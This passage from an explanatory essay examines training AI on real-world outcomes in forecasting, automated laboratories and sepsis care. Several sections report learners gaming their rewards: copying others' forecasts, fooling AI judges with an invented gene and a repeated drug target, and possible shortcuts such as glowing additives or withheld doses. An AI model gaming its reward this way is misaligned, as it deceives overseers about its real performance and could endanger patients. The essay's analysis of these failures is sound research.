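The model also learned to search better. Other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, forecast more accurately from articles found by the trained model than from those found by the untrained one, though the difference was only 0.011 to 0.016. Letting the model keep a notebook from one date to the next didn't help. Training rewarded each forecast separately, so a useful note written in April got no credit when it improved a forecast in May. This is the credit assignment problem again.

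In 2026, another developer trained DeepSeek V3.1 in an environment closer to the full internet. The model could search old versions of Wikipedia and a news service, open web pages saved by the Wayback Machine, and look up financial data that stopped at the cutoff. In earlier experiments with fixed summaries, improvement had levelled off at a point that depended on the summaries' length. In the new environment, scores were still improving when the developer reported them, although the test had only 100 questions. A version of the model also won a few hundred dollars in live Metaculus contests, so at least some of what it learned carried over to the real web.

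### Market prices as a substitute for results

That developer first trained on Polymarket prices as a proxy for results. If an event has a 70% chance, the result is 1 or 0, while the price is probably near 0.7 every time. The price contains much less luck, is available long before the event, and makes training more stable.

The model improved quickly on heavily traded questions, but the improvement transferred poorly to other kinds. The developer attributes this to the amount of online commentary that heavily traded questions attract, which lets the model raise its reward by finding someone else's forecast. That doesn't help with questions nobody has discussed. This explanation is untested, but it fits a live experiment by Metaculus, which tuned a bot's written instructions to agree with the platform's human forecasters. The tuned bot agreed with them more closely, but in the next tournament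 it earned 2.76 points per question, while the original earned 4.71.

Training on prices also limits a learner, since one that reproduces them perfectly is only as good as the market. Testing against prices has the same problem. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to outperform Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but measured performance by closeness to the market's probabilities, so the result doesn't show which model better predicted the events themselves.

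### Where forecasting stands

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test, takes half of its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

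The institute acknowledges that it last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment it uses to bridge the gap grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives these limits more weight. It objects that in 2024 the superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* also notes that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions.

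ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after correcting for those that would look good by chance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the comparison uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the question. Of the 273 systems on the public leaderboard, 69 scored higher than they would have by copying the older price, which was the one entrants were given, but most scored lower. On the test's scale, copying that price scores 70.9, the superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system scores 76.6, so a system that matches the superforecasters on these questions does only modestly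 better than the price.

Newer contests gave similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. On 1 December, Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap within the range of chance, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places.

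Outcome training explains only part of this. Cassi's system relies mainly on a careful research procedure and several models used together, and Mantic says the most successful approach in tournaments had been an ordinary commercial model combined with good research. Training on events has made weaker models competitive with stronger ones, but the published experiments don't yet show whether it can improve the strongest models by a similar amount.

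### Wrong answers and leaks from the future

Even when an event is objective, a language model usually decides what happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved the questions, and the pipeline dropped any that it couldn't settle with high confidence. Turtel and colleagues argue that its mistakes only add noise, since it never sees the forecasts. That is true of random mistakes, but a resolver that finds no report of an event may conclude that the event didn't happen. A forecaster trained on those answers would learn what newspapers cover as well as what occurs.

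Information from after the cutoff can also reach the model, and this does more harm in training than in testing because the learner earns more reward for exploiting it. Sometimes the model can infer the answer from the mere fact that a question has resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question written in 2021 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. Suppose a developer puts it to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used set had resolved early in this way.

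Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited to older pages. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and today's ranking software reflects what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which hardly anyone outside the field would have been looking for at the time. Training questions can also leak answers to one another. For example, a model that has just learned who won an election can easily forecast the primaries that preceded it.

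Developers have partial remedies. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, so that both answers were possible, and used OpenAI's o3 to discard questions whose news stories revealed too much. Forecast-Dojo does not use commercial search engines. A live contest is still the cleanest check, because no archive can contain an answer that doesn't exist yet, but it brings back the wait for outcomes.

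### Forecasts that people act on

Decision-makers usually want to know what will happen if they do something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this kind of forecasting as largely untested. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried such conditional questions, about a year before that essay, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Even a good answer to a conditional question can mislead. For example, voters may elect the opposition because the economy is already failing, so an opposition victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. Events also happen only once, so there is no record of what would have followed from a different choice. The institute is therefore testing forecasters on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

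Archived events also leave out the effect of the forecast itself, since nobody could read it at the time. Suppose a school uses a program to forecast which pupils will pass an exam. The program gives one pupil a 30% chance, the school arranges extra lessons, and the pupil passes. The Brier loss is 0.49, although the forecast served the school's purpose. Training on live forecasts would include this influence in the reward, but it could make the problem worse. A forecast that a bank will fail may frighten customers into withdrawing their money, and the program would then score well for predicting a failure it helped to cause. The problem is greater for advice, even with hindsight feedback, because people ask for advice in order to act on it.

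## Laboratories: using experimental results as feedback

Researchers in a laboratory can run the same reaction twice, changing one ingredient to see what difference it makes, whereas forecasters see each event only once. An AI system can also choose the next experiment, so it isn't limited to learning from past events. The drawback is that every result costs money and takes time.

Researchers can use an experimental result in two ways. They can add it to the model's *context*, the text the model receives as input, and ask the model to plan the next experiment. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Alternatively, they can turn the result into a reward and update the weights. If the percentages tutor receives last term's exam marks before planning a lesson, it is using them as context. It may teach better that day, but if someone deletes the marks, it will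 go back to teaching as it did before. Reports of AI "learning from the lab" often don't distinguish between these two uses, and in the best-known successes researchers only added the results to the context.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had cut the cost of *cell-free protein synthesis*, a way of making proteins without living cells, by 40%. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the experiment in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In this process, technicians break open bacteria and keep the liquid from inside them, the *lysate*, which contains the machinery for building proteins. They then add DNA that encodes the protein they want, salts, sugars, amino acids and a source of energy. The yield depends on the mixture in ways that are hard to predict.

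GPT-5 had to find the mixture that made one test protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein glows green, so its brightness can be used to measure how much of it a reaction has made. In each round, GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 tiny wells, testing up to 78 mixtures per plate in four wells each. Software rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out. Robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the yields as a data file, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. Smith and colleagues report no change to the model's weights.

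Over six months, the six rounds used 480 plates and about 29,500 mixtures. The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous best, from a 2025 study by Olsen and colleagues. It yielded 3.04 grams per litre, 27% more than Olsen's 2.39. Smith and colleagues used the same unit prices as Olsen, but they took Olsen's yield from the publication and did not remake the mixture in their own laboratory, so differences in equipment or lysate could explain part of the gap.

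The published figures also show roughly where the saving came from. Olsen's mixture cost $1,676 per litre, and the new one about 422 × 3.04 = $1,283. Cheaper salts, sugars and other reagents account for only about $65 of the $393 difference. Nearly all the rest came from using less lysate and DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5's main contribution seems to have been finding mixtures that made more protein from these smaller amounts.

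Costs dropped sharply in the fourth round, but by then Ginkgo's staff had switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate. GPT-5 had also gained internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and a copy of Olsen's paper. The study can't separate the effects of these changes from what GPT-5 learned from its earlier results.

Besides loading the machines, people wrote the robots' instructions, bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and adjusted stock solutions when GPT-5 noted that identical wells were giving very different yields. They also retested the most promising mixtures by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. GPT-5's designs were reliable, with basic flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one of those, a unit conversion error left every well with just two sugars.

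Before it saw Olsen's paper, GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients that made Olsen's mixture cheap. This shows that it knew a lot of relevant biochemistry, but not that it learned from the results. Smith and colleagues did not run a parallel search in which GPT-5 received no results, or a search guided by an ordinary statistical method. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a summary of an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the success to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across many parallel hypotheses, rather than to greater intelligence. If that's right, a simpler planner with the same robots might have done nearly as well.

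### Shuffling the results

To test whether a model uses experimental results, researchers need to compare it with a model that gets none, and preferably also with one that gets false results. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues at Owkin, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, made both comparisons in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026). They used a public collection of microscope images of cells in which researchers had disabled about 8,000 genes, one at a time. Those researchers had also measured thousands of features of the cells, such as the brightness of the nucleus.

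The AI agent had to find genes whose loss significantly changed one chosen feature. It picked 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The laboratory work was already complete, so a computer could look up the results immediately, which made 800 runs practical. These runs covered ten features and eight versions of the set-up, with ten repeats of each combination. The table shows the average number of genes found by two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model.

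| What the agent received | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | not tested | 18.4 |
| Real results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| Real results, more detail on each gene and a running list of hypotheses | not tested | 31.4 |

Random gene selection found 11.0, and a standard statistical optimiser that received the results found 19.5. Wainrib and colleagues deliberately kept the optimiser simple, so a better one might narrow the gap. Their headline figure, a 53.4% increase from feedback, compares the best agent with the one that received no results. The simpler agent with real results improved by about 44%.

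In the shuffled version, the computer randomly reassigned the "hit" and "miss" labels among the genes tested in each round, which kept the length of the agent's instructions and the number of hits the same. The agent given these shuffled results did no better than the agent without results, and on four of the ten features it did significantly worse, because it pursued families of genes unrelated to the feature. This is strong evidence that Sonnet 4.6 was acting on the content of the results.

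When real results showed that one protein in a cooperating group mattered, the agent tested the others. The software helped by listing the most common opening letters among the names of successful genes, because related genes often have similar names.

The feedback did little for Sonnet 4.5. About 45% of the genes it proposed after seeing results were real but missing from the collection, so the software replaced them with random choices. For Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 9%. This probably explains part of the difference between the models, but Sonnet 4.6 may also know more biology and reason better. A 2025 study by Gupta, Hartford and Liu found that shuffling the results made no difference, and Wainrib and colleagues suggest this was partly because the study used weaker models.

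The replayed data made the task easier than real laboratory work. Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026) notes that the feedback was clean and instant, whereas real experiments involve noise, batch differences and waits of days or weeks. The models may also have read papers about this collection during training, although that would have helped the agent that received no results as well.

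### Plans to train on experiments

Wainrib and colleagues note that whatever an agent learns in its context disappears when the session ends, and they suggest reinforcement learning on experimental outcomes as a next step. Periodic Labs, founded in 2025 with $300 million in initial funding, wants to do this with new materials. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who led the later stages of training at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind.

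Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* quotes the company's plan to build "a physical reward function" in which "the ground truth is the experiment". A model would propose a material, robots would mix and heat powders, and the measurements would become the reward. Cubuk told *Physics Today* in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* that theory and simulations are not enough for solid-state physics. Published results are not enough either. In an interview reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Fedus said that two groups can run the same experiment and get different results, that papers leave out crucial details, and that almost nobody publishes failures.

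a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs*, written by one of the company's backers, goes further. It argues that when you predict a material's properties and then make it, "you know definitively whether you were right". That is too strong. If the powder doesn't turn into the predicted crystal, the prediction may be wrong, or the furnace may have been too cool. Fedus's own remarks about details missing from papers suggest how often the second explanation could apply.

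So far, these are statements of intent. Periodic's first model, Neon, came out in September 2026 and interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which reveal how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. The company trained it further on data from its own laboratory and reports that it beats GPT-6 Astra on a test the company built. Such training can consist of copying correct interpretations, so Periodic may not have used experimental results as a reward. Interpreting a pattern is also a narrower skill than deciding which material to make.

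Lila Sciences, another competitor, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars and is building similar automated laboratories, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). Training on experiments at scale would require an automated laboratory, but the laboratory's data could just as well go into a model's context or into ordinary prediction software. Radical AI feeds its measurements back into a system that predicts the properties of materials.

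### Published training runs

In 2023, Volk and colleagues described AlphaFlow, a self-driving chemistry laboratory that used reinforcement learning to discover and improve multi-step reactions. It was specialized for one kind of chemistry. Published examples of a general language model learning from physical experiments are much harder to find.

The nearest comparison may be *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which rewarded a language model for ideas that improved other AI systems. Software turned each idea into code and ran it. The reward was the resulting accuracy in one task and 1 divided by the prediction error in the other. Ideas whose code failed to run earned 0. The average reward rose during training, but the best reward did not.

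That is a serious limitation for research, where one excellent idea can be more valuable than a hundred fair ones. Suppose half of a model's ideas crash and score 0, and the other half score 0.6. The average is 0.3. If the model learns to propose only ideas that run, the average doubles to 0.6 even though its best ideas are no better than before. The study doesn't establish that this happened, but the reward would encourage it. Designers could reward only ideas that beat the best result so far, but then almost every attempt would receive no reward and learning would be very slow.

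### Noise, cost and speed

Laboratory measurements vary even when nobody changes the experiment. In Ginkgo's early plates, the spread among identical wells was more than 40% of their average yield. Averaging four wells halves the spread to about 20%, and the difference between two such averages has a spread of about 28%. A real improvement of 27%, the gain in yield that the study eventually reported, would have been hard to distinguish from chance. After the staff improved the stock solutions, the typical spread among wells fell to 17%, and the spread of the difference fell to about 12%.

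More copies on the same plate don't remove differences between plates. Ginkgo's plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, and some went through a different six-hour procedure with shaking. If longer incubation raised the yield, a learner would be rewarded for the delay. Designers can reduce this problem by putting all the attempts they want to compare on one plate and rewarding each for its difference from the plate's average. Anything that adds the same amount to every well then cancels out. But differences in the lysate might help some mixtures more than others, and subtracting the average wouldn't correct for that.

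Cost limits training more than it limits planning. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the Kelly interview, automation is moving research spending from 95% overhead to 90% reagents, which gives ten times as much data per dollar. But every test still requires paying for reagents, whereas checking another arithmetic answer costs almost nothing.

How quickly a laboratory can provide feedback depends on the field. Rock-Torcivia reports that Radical AI can make and test just over 25 alloys a day. One of the forecasting models trained on 5,120 questions with four attempts at each, or 20,480 attempts in total, and testing that many alloys would take Radical AI more than two years. Biology experiments in tiny wells are much faster. Smith and colleagues produced almost 150,000 data points in six months and consider that enough to support reinforcement learning. That may be enough data, but each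 of their rounds took about a month on average, so a model trained between rounds would have had only a few chances to test what it had learned.

### When the assay misses the point

An *assay* is a laboratory test that measures one property, and a mixture or material can do well on it without having the property the researchers want. For example, Smith and colleagues screened mixtures in the small wells of Ginkgo's plates but calculated the cost from tubes, where more oxygen reaches the liquid and yields are higher. Of the six mixtures they list as the best, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells, at 0.29 grams per litre. The one with the highest yield in the wells, 0.78 grams per litre, came fifth in the tubes. The measurements are noisy, and six mixtures are too few to show how well the two tests agree. But a model rewarded for yields in the wells could easily become good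 at making protein with little oxygen, which matters less in a tube.

The test protein was a proxy for the proteins that people need. When Smith and colleagues used one of the six mixtures to make twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six of them, although a more sensitive test detected nine. Brightness also has a weakness as a reward, because a learner could raise it by adding an ingredient that glows.

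Counting hits can also distort research. In the gene experiment, an agent that found one important part of a protein complex could then find nearly all the others. Each part counted as a discovery, though a biologist would learn much less from the tenth than from the first. Training a model on that count would do little to encourage a search for unfamiliar biology.

Calculations can replace an assay, but they are a further step removed from the real-world outcome. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested whether seven models could find new materials to carry heat out of stacked computer chips. Every model proposed materials that passed the computed checks, averaging between 1.3 and 4.0 per run. Only one proposal, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route. Drug developers face the same problem with more steps between test and outcome, since a compound that works in a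 dish may do nothing for a patient.

### AI judges in place of experiments

When experiments are too slow or expensive, developers often have another model estimate the result. This happens even in research that needs only computers. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose improvements to other models. Testing each proposal would require a new training run, so a second model predicts the gain, guided by records of real experiments, and the reward is based on that prediction. Repeated proposals rank below all valid ones, because the predictor might otherwise keep giving high scores to an idea that has already been tested.

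Owkin's *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery* describes a reward that uses no experimental results. The company wanted a model to propose new targets for cancer drugs, and proving a target right might take years. Five AI judges with access to web searches scored each idea for novelty, scientific rationale, how easily a drug could reach the target, clinical feasibility and likely revenue, and Owkin combined the scores into one reward. The judges were consistent on revenue and on whether a drug could reach the target, but noisier on novelty and clinical feasibility.

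The learner soon exploited the judges. It proposed attacking TREG3R, a gene that does not exist, in liver cancer. The idea came with a convincing explanation and scored high for novelty. Owkin added an automatic check against a list of real genes and gave a reward of 0 to any idea that failed. The learner also began proposing the same target, CXCR4, for every cancer. Owkin solved this by restoring a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Many developers now leave this penalty out of this kind of training.

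Three hours of training raised the model's average score on new questions from 0.47 to 0.63, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5, a far larger model. Owkin writes that the ideas became specific enough for its scientists to take into the laboratory. But the model was trained to raise these scores, so the increase shows that it learned to satisfy the judges, and Owkin reports no experiments on the targets themselves. It next plans to have AI agents test the ideas statistically on data from real patients, which would at least provide evidence that doesn't come from the judges.

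The Ginkgo study is a rare comparison of an AI judge's scores with laboratory results. In the first three rounds, a second language model, instructed to act as the head of a laboratory, scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high scores and some from designs with low scores, and costs continued to fall in the next two rounds, when Smith and colleagues chose among valid designs at random. They don't regard this as conclusive, and too much else changed between rounds for it to be. Owkin could run a cleaner test by taking a few dozen of its model's ideas, half with high scores and half with low scores, and trying them all in cells. A sample that small would reveal only a strong link between scores and results, but a weaker link wouldn't make the judge worth training on.

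## Medicine: survival as a reward and the measurements that replace it

Hospitals record whether patients live or die, so medicine has an outcome signal that is important and hard to dispute. But a learner can't try out doses on patients, so it usually has to learn from records of the treatments doctors chose, which show little about what other treatments would have done. Survival can also take months or years to observe, so researchers often reward a measurement they can get sooner, such as blood pressure.

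### Ninety-day survival as the reward

*Sepsis* is a reaction to infection in which the body's organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with fluids given into a vein and with *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a learner for these decisions, in *Nature Medicine*. It is now mainly of historical interest, but most later work on the problem starts from it.

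The researchers used the records of about 100,000 intensive-care patients (Wighton, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London announcement). They trained the program on 17,083 admissions to one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and assigned each step to one of 750 states, each a group of patients with similar vital signs and test results. The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no reward at the steps before that.

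The program counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. It then worked backwards from the two possible endings:

Q(s, a) = γ × [P(s₁ | s, a) V(s₁) + P(s₂ | s, a) V(s₂) + …]

Q(s, a) is the value of giving treatment a in state s, P(s₁ | s, a) is the share of patients given a in state s who then moved to state s₁, and V(s₁) is the value of that state if the best treatment follows. Survival and death have fixed values of +100 and −100, and γ is the discount factor. The policy assigns each state the treatment with the highest value.

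On average, the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given. The researchers estimated that its policy would have earned a higher reward than the doctors' decisions. In the test hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI Clinician recommended.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues explain why they didn't reward a measurement available sooner than survival. In several trials, treatment had improved blood pressure, urine output or blood oxygen without improving survival, and sometimes survival got worse. In a trial published in 2000, patients whose ventilators delivered smaller breaths had less oxygen in their blood at first, but 31% of them died, compared with 40% of those who received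 larger breaths.

### Why the records mislead a learner

Suppose 200 patients look identical in the records, but half are much sicker in ways nobody wrote down. Their doctors can see this and give a high dose to most of the sicker half.

| Patients | Deaths on high dose | Deaths on low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker half | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Other half | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
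| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The high dose saves lives in both halves. But a learner that can't tell the halves apart has only the bottom row, so it learns to give the low dose. This is *confounding*, in which some factor, here severity, affects both the treatment and the result. A larger database doesn't help, because the learner reaches the same wrong conclusion with more confidence.

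The AI Clinician's 750 states separated patients by recorded severity, but the factors they left out remain a problem. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) says the central problem for intensive-care learners is that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the record only partly captures. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review of sepsis software, notes that these learners assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true".

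In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including Komorowski, trained learners on 19,275 sepsis patients with a similar set of states, the same 25 actions and a reward for survival. The learners tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records held almost no examples of leaving them untreated, so the learners rated this rarely tried option above treatments with known bad results.

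Small numbers make this worse. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a 2019 critique that the usual treatments for severely ill patients have consistently low values, while rare ones can have high but noisy values. Suppose every treatment in some state gives a 45% chance of survival. A treatment that doctors used 400 times will show a survival rate close to 45%. One they used four times has a 24% chance of showing three or more survivors, a rate of at least 75%. With five such rare treatments, there is about a 75% chance that at least one looks that good, and the learner picks whichever looks best.

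Komorowski and colleagues had anticipated this and barred the AI Clinician from treatments that doctors almost never used. In 513 of the 750 states, it recommended a treatment that doctors had used more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, its advice was based on a small minority of cases.

### Grading a policy on other people's treatments

The researchers also had to estimate how well the policy would do without using it on anyone. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives each past patient a weight:

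weight = product over all steps of (chance that the new policy gives this treatment ÷ chance that doctors give it)

The average reward, weighted this way, estimates what the new policy would earn. If the policy always gives the same treatment in a given state, it has zero chance of giving any other, so a single disagreement with the doctor removes the patient from the calculation. If the policy and the doctors agree 60% of the time and a stay lasts 13 steps, the chance of agreeing at every step is 0.6¹³, or about 0.13%, which leaves about five patients out of 3,855.

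Of the 3,855 test patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study, on average only 25 counted toward the evaluation of a policy. Those 25 patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients counted.

An alternative is to estimate the reward from the learner's own model of how patients progress, which uses all the data. With this study's discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would earn about 0.95¹³ × 100, or 51. The doctors, who lost 21% of patients, earned about 30. The learned policy's estimated reward was about 70, which would mean saving everyone and sending them home in about half the usual time.

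One of the importance-sampling methods ranked never treating anyone above all the other policies, including the doctors'. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those who had needed neither drug nor fluid, and they were the healthiest. Other critics of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues, found the same pattern. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accept that the estimate for the no-drug policy is biased, but say the bias can't explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That rules out the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's advice were otherwise similar to those whose treatment didn't.

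The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the advice has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended, and got the same U-shaped curve, lowest where the two agreed. The curve looked much the same for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that gave no treatment. Most doses are small, so most recommendations are close to zero on the scale of the graph, and the patients with large gaps are mainly those who received a lot of drug because they were very ill.

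None of this shows that the AI Clinician's advice was bad. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the next step, which was to run it in British hospitals in "shadow mode", where the doctors on duty don't see its recommendations. The project's stated aim was to check acceptability and feasibility before any larger clinical trial. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a registry entry, covers a follow-up that puts the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units.

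### Sepsis research in 2025 and 2026

Doctors treating septic shock usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin. The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), trained a learner on 3,608 patients to decide only whether to add vasopressin each hour. In 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87%, while doctors started it in 31%. The odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the rule, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

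The researchers calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain this away if it made both death and departure from the rule about 1.46 times as likely. That isn't much in intensive care, and the model had no information on where the infection was or when doctors had drained or removed it.

The reward combined survival with four short-term measures: blood pressure, an organ-failure score, blood lactate and the dose of norepinephrine. Adding vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so the learner may have earned reward for starting vasopressin whether or not the patient benefited. The association with survival was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave every component equal weight, or when they used two-hour steps. Zhao argues that if small changes in the reward produce very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the reward rather than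 a best policy. A loss of significance is a milder sign of the same problem. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

A randomised trial can settle such questions. PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a comparison of a lower and a higher threshold for adding vasopressin, which is close to the question the learner was used to answer from records.

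Another trial has already tested something like the AI Clinician's average advice. ARISE FLUIDS randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, to either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* reports that survival at 90 days was similar. The median patient in each group spent 76 of the 90 days alive and out of hospital, according to the abstract quoted in St Emlyn's' *To squeeze or not to squeeze*. Fluid on the lungs was rarer with early vasopressors, at 0.6% compared with 5.0%. The trial makes it less likely that doctors were losing many lives simply by giving too much fluid and too little vasopressor. It doesn't rule out gains from adjusting doses to each patient, because it compared two fixed strategies for the first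 day.

Researchers now use language models in this field too, and face the same limits. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate doctors' doses, then used a separate value function, learned from patients' outcomes, to choose among several doses the model proposed. They avoided training the model directly on survival because of the credit assignment problem and because the records contain no results for treatments that nobody gave.

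Their design keeps the policy close to what doctors do. If the imitating model gives some dose a 1% chance and the system draws eight candidates, the final policy can choose that dose at most 8% of the time. Pei and colleagues estimate that their policy would get more reward than the doctors did, but they based this on records from the Boston database that the AI Clinician learned from. Those patients entered hospital between 2001 and 2012, and treatment has changed since.

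Other researchers have replaced survival with a measure available sooner. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides simulated sepsis patients for testing learners, and bases the reward on an organ-failure score because it can be tracked throughout the hospital stay. But the heart and circulation part of that score depends on the vasopressor dose, and a higher dose counts as worse failure. A learner could therefore improve the score by giving less of the drug, even to a patient who needs it.

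### Better heartbeats, more deaths

The best-known warning about replacing survival with a quicker measurement comes from a drug trial that involved no artificial learner. After a heart attack, many people have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors were prescribing drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasonably expecting this to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did.

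The researchers first gave each patient a drug and checked that it cut the extra beats by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Excluding patients who had not responded should have favoured the drugs. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months.

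| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 people who took them, mostly from the kind of event they were supposed to prevent. They work by slowing the electrical signal that spreads through the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle.

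A *surrogate endpoint* is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome, as doctors had used the count of extra beats in place of survival. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is legitimate. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Y is the outcome, S is the surrogate and W is the treatment. The formula requires all of the treatment's effect on the outcome to show up in the surrogate, so once you know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome.

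To see that CAST violates the condition, suppose that it holds and that patients have either few extra beats or many. The death rate is then

P(death | W) = P(death | few) × P(few | W) + P(death | many) × P(many | W)

Under Prentice's condition, P(death | few) and P(death | many) would be the same in both arms. The drug moves patients from "many" to "few", and patients with few extra beats die less often, so the drug arm should have had fewer deaths. It had more than twice as many, so among patients with the same number of extra beats, those on the drug must have been more likely to die.

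The extra beats did predict death in patients who took no drug. A surrogate can therefore pass every check against past records and still fail once a treatment targets it. Prentice's condition is also specific to each treatment. A measurement might be a good surrogate in trials of one drug and a poor one in trials of another that does harm the measurement misses.

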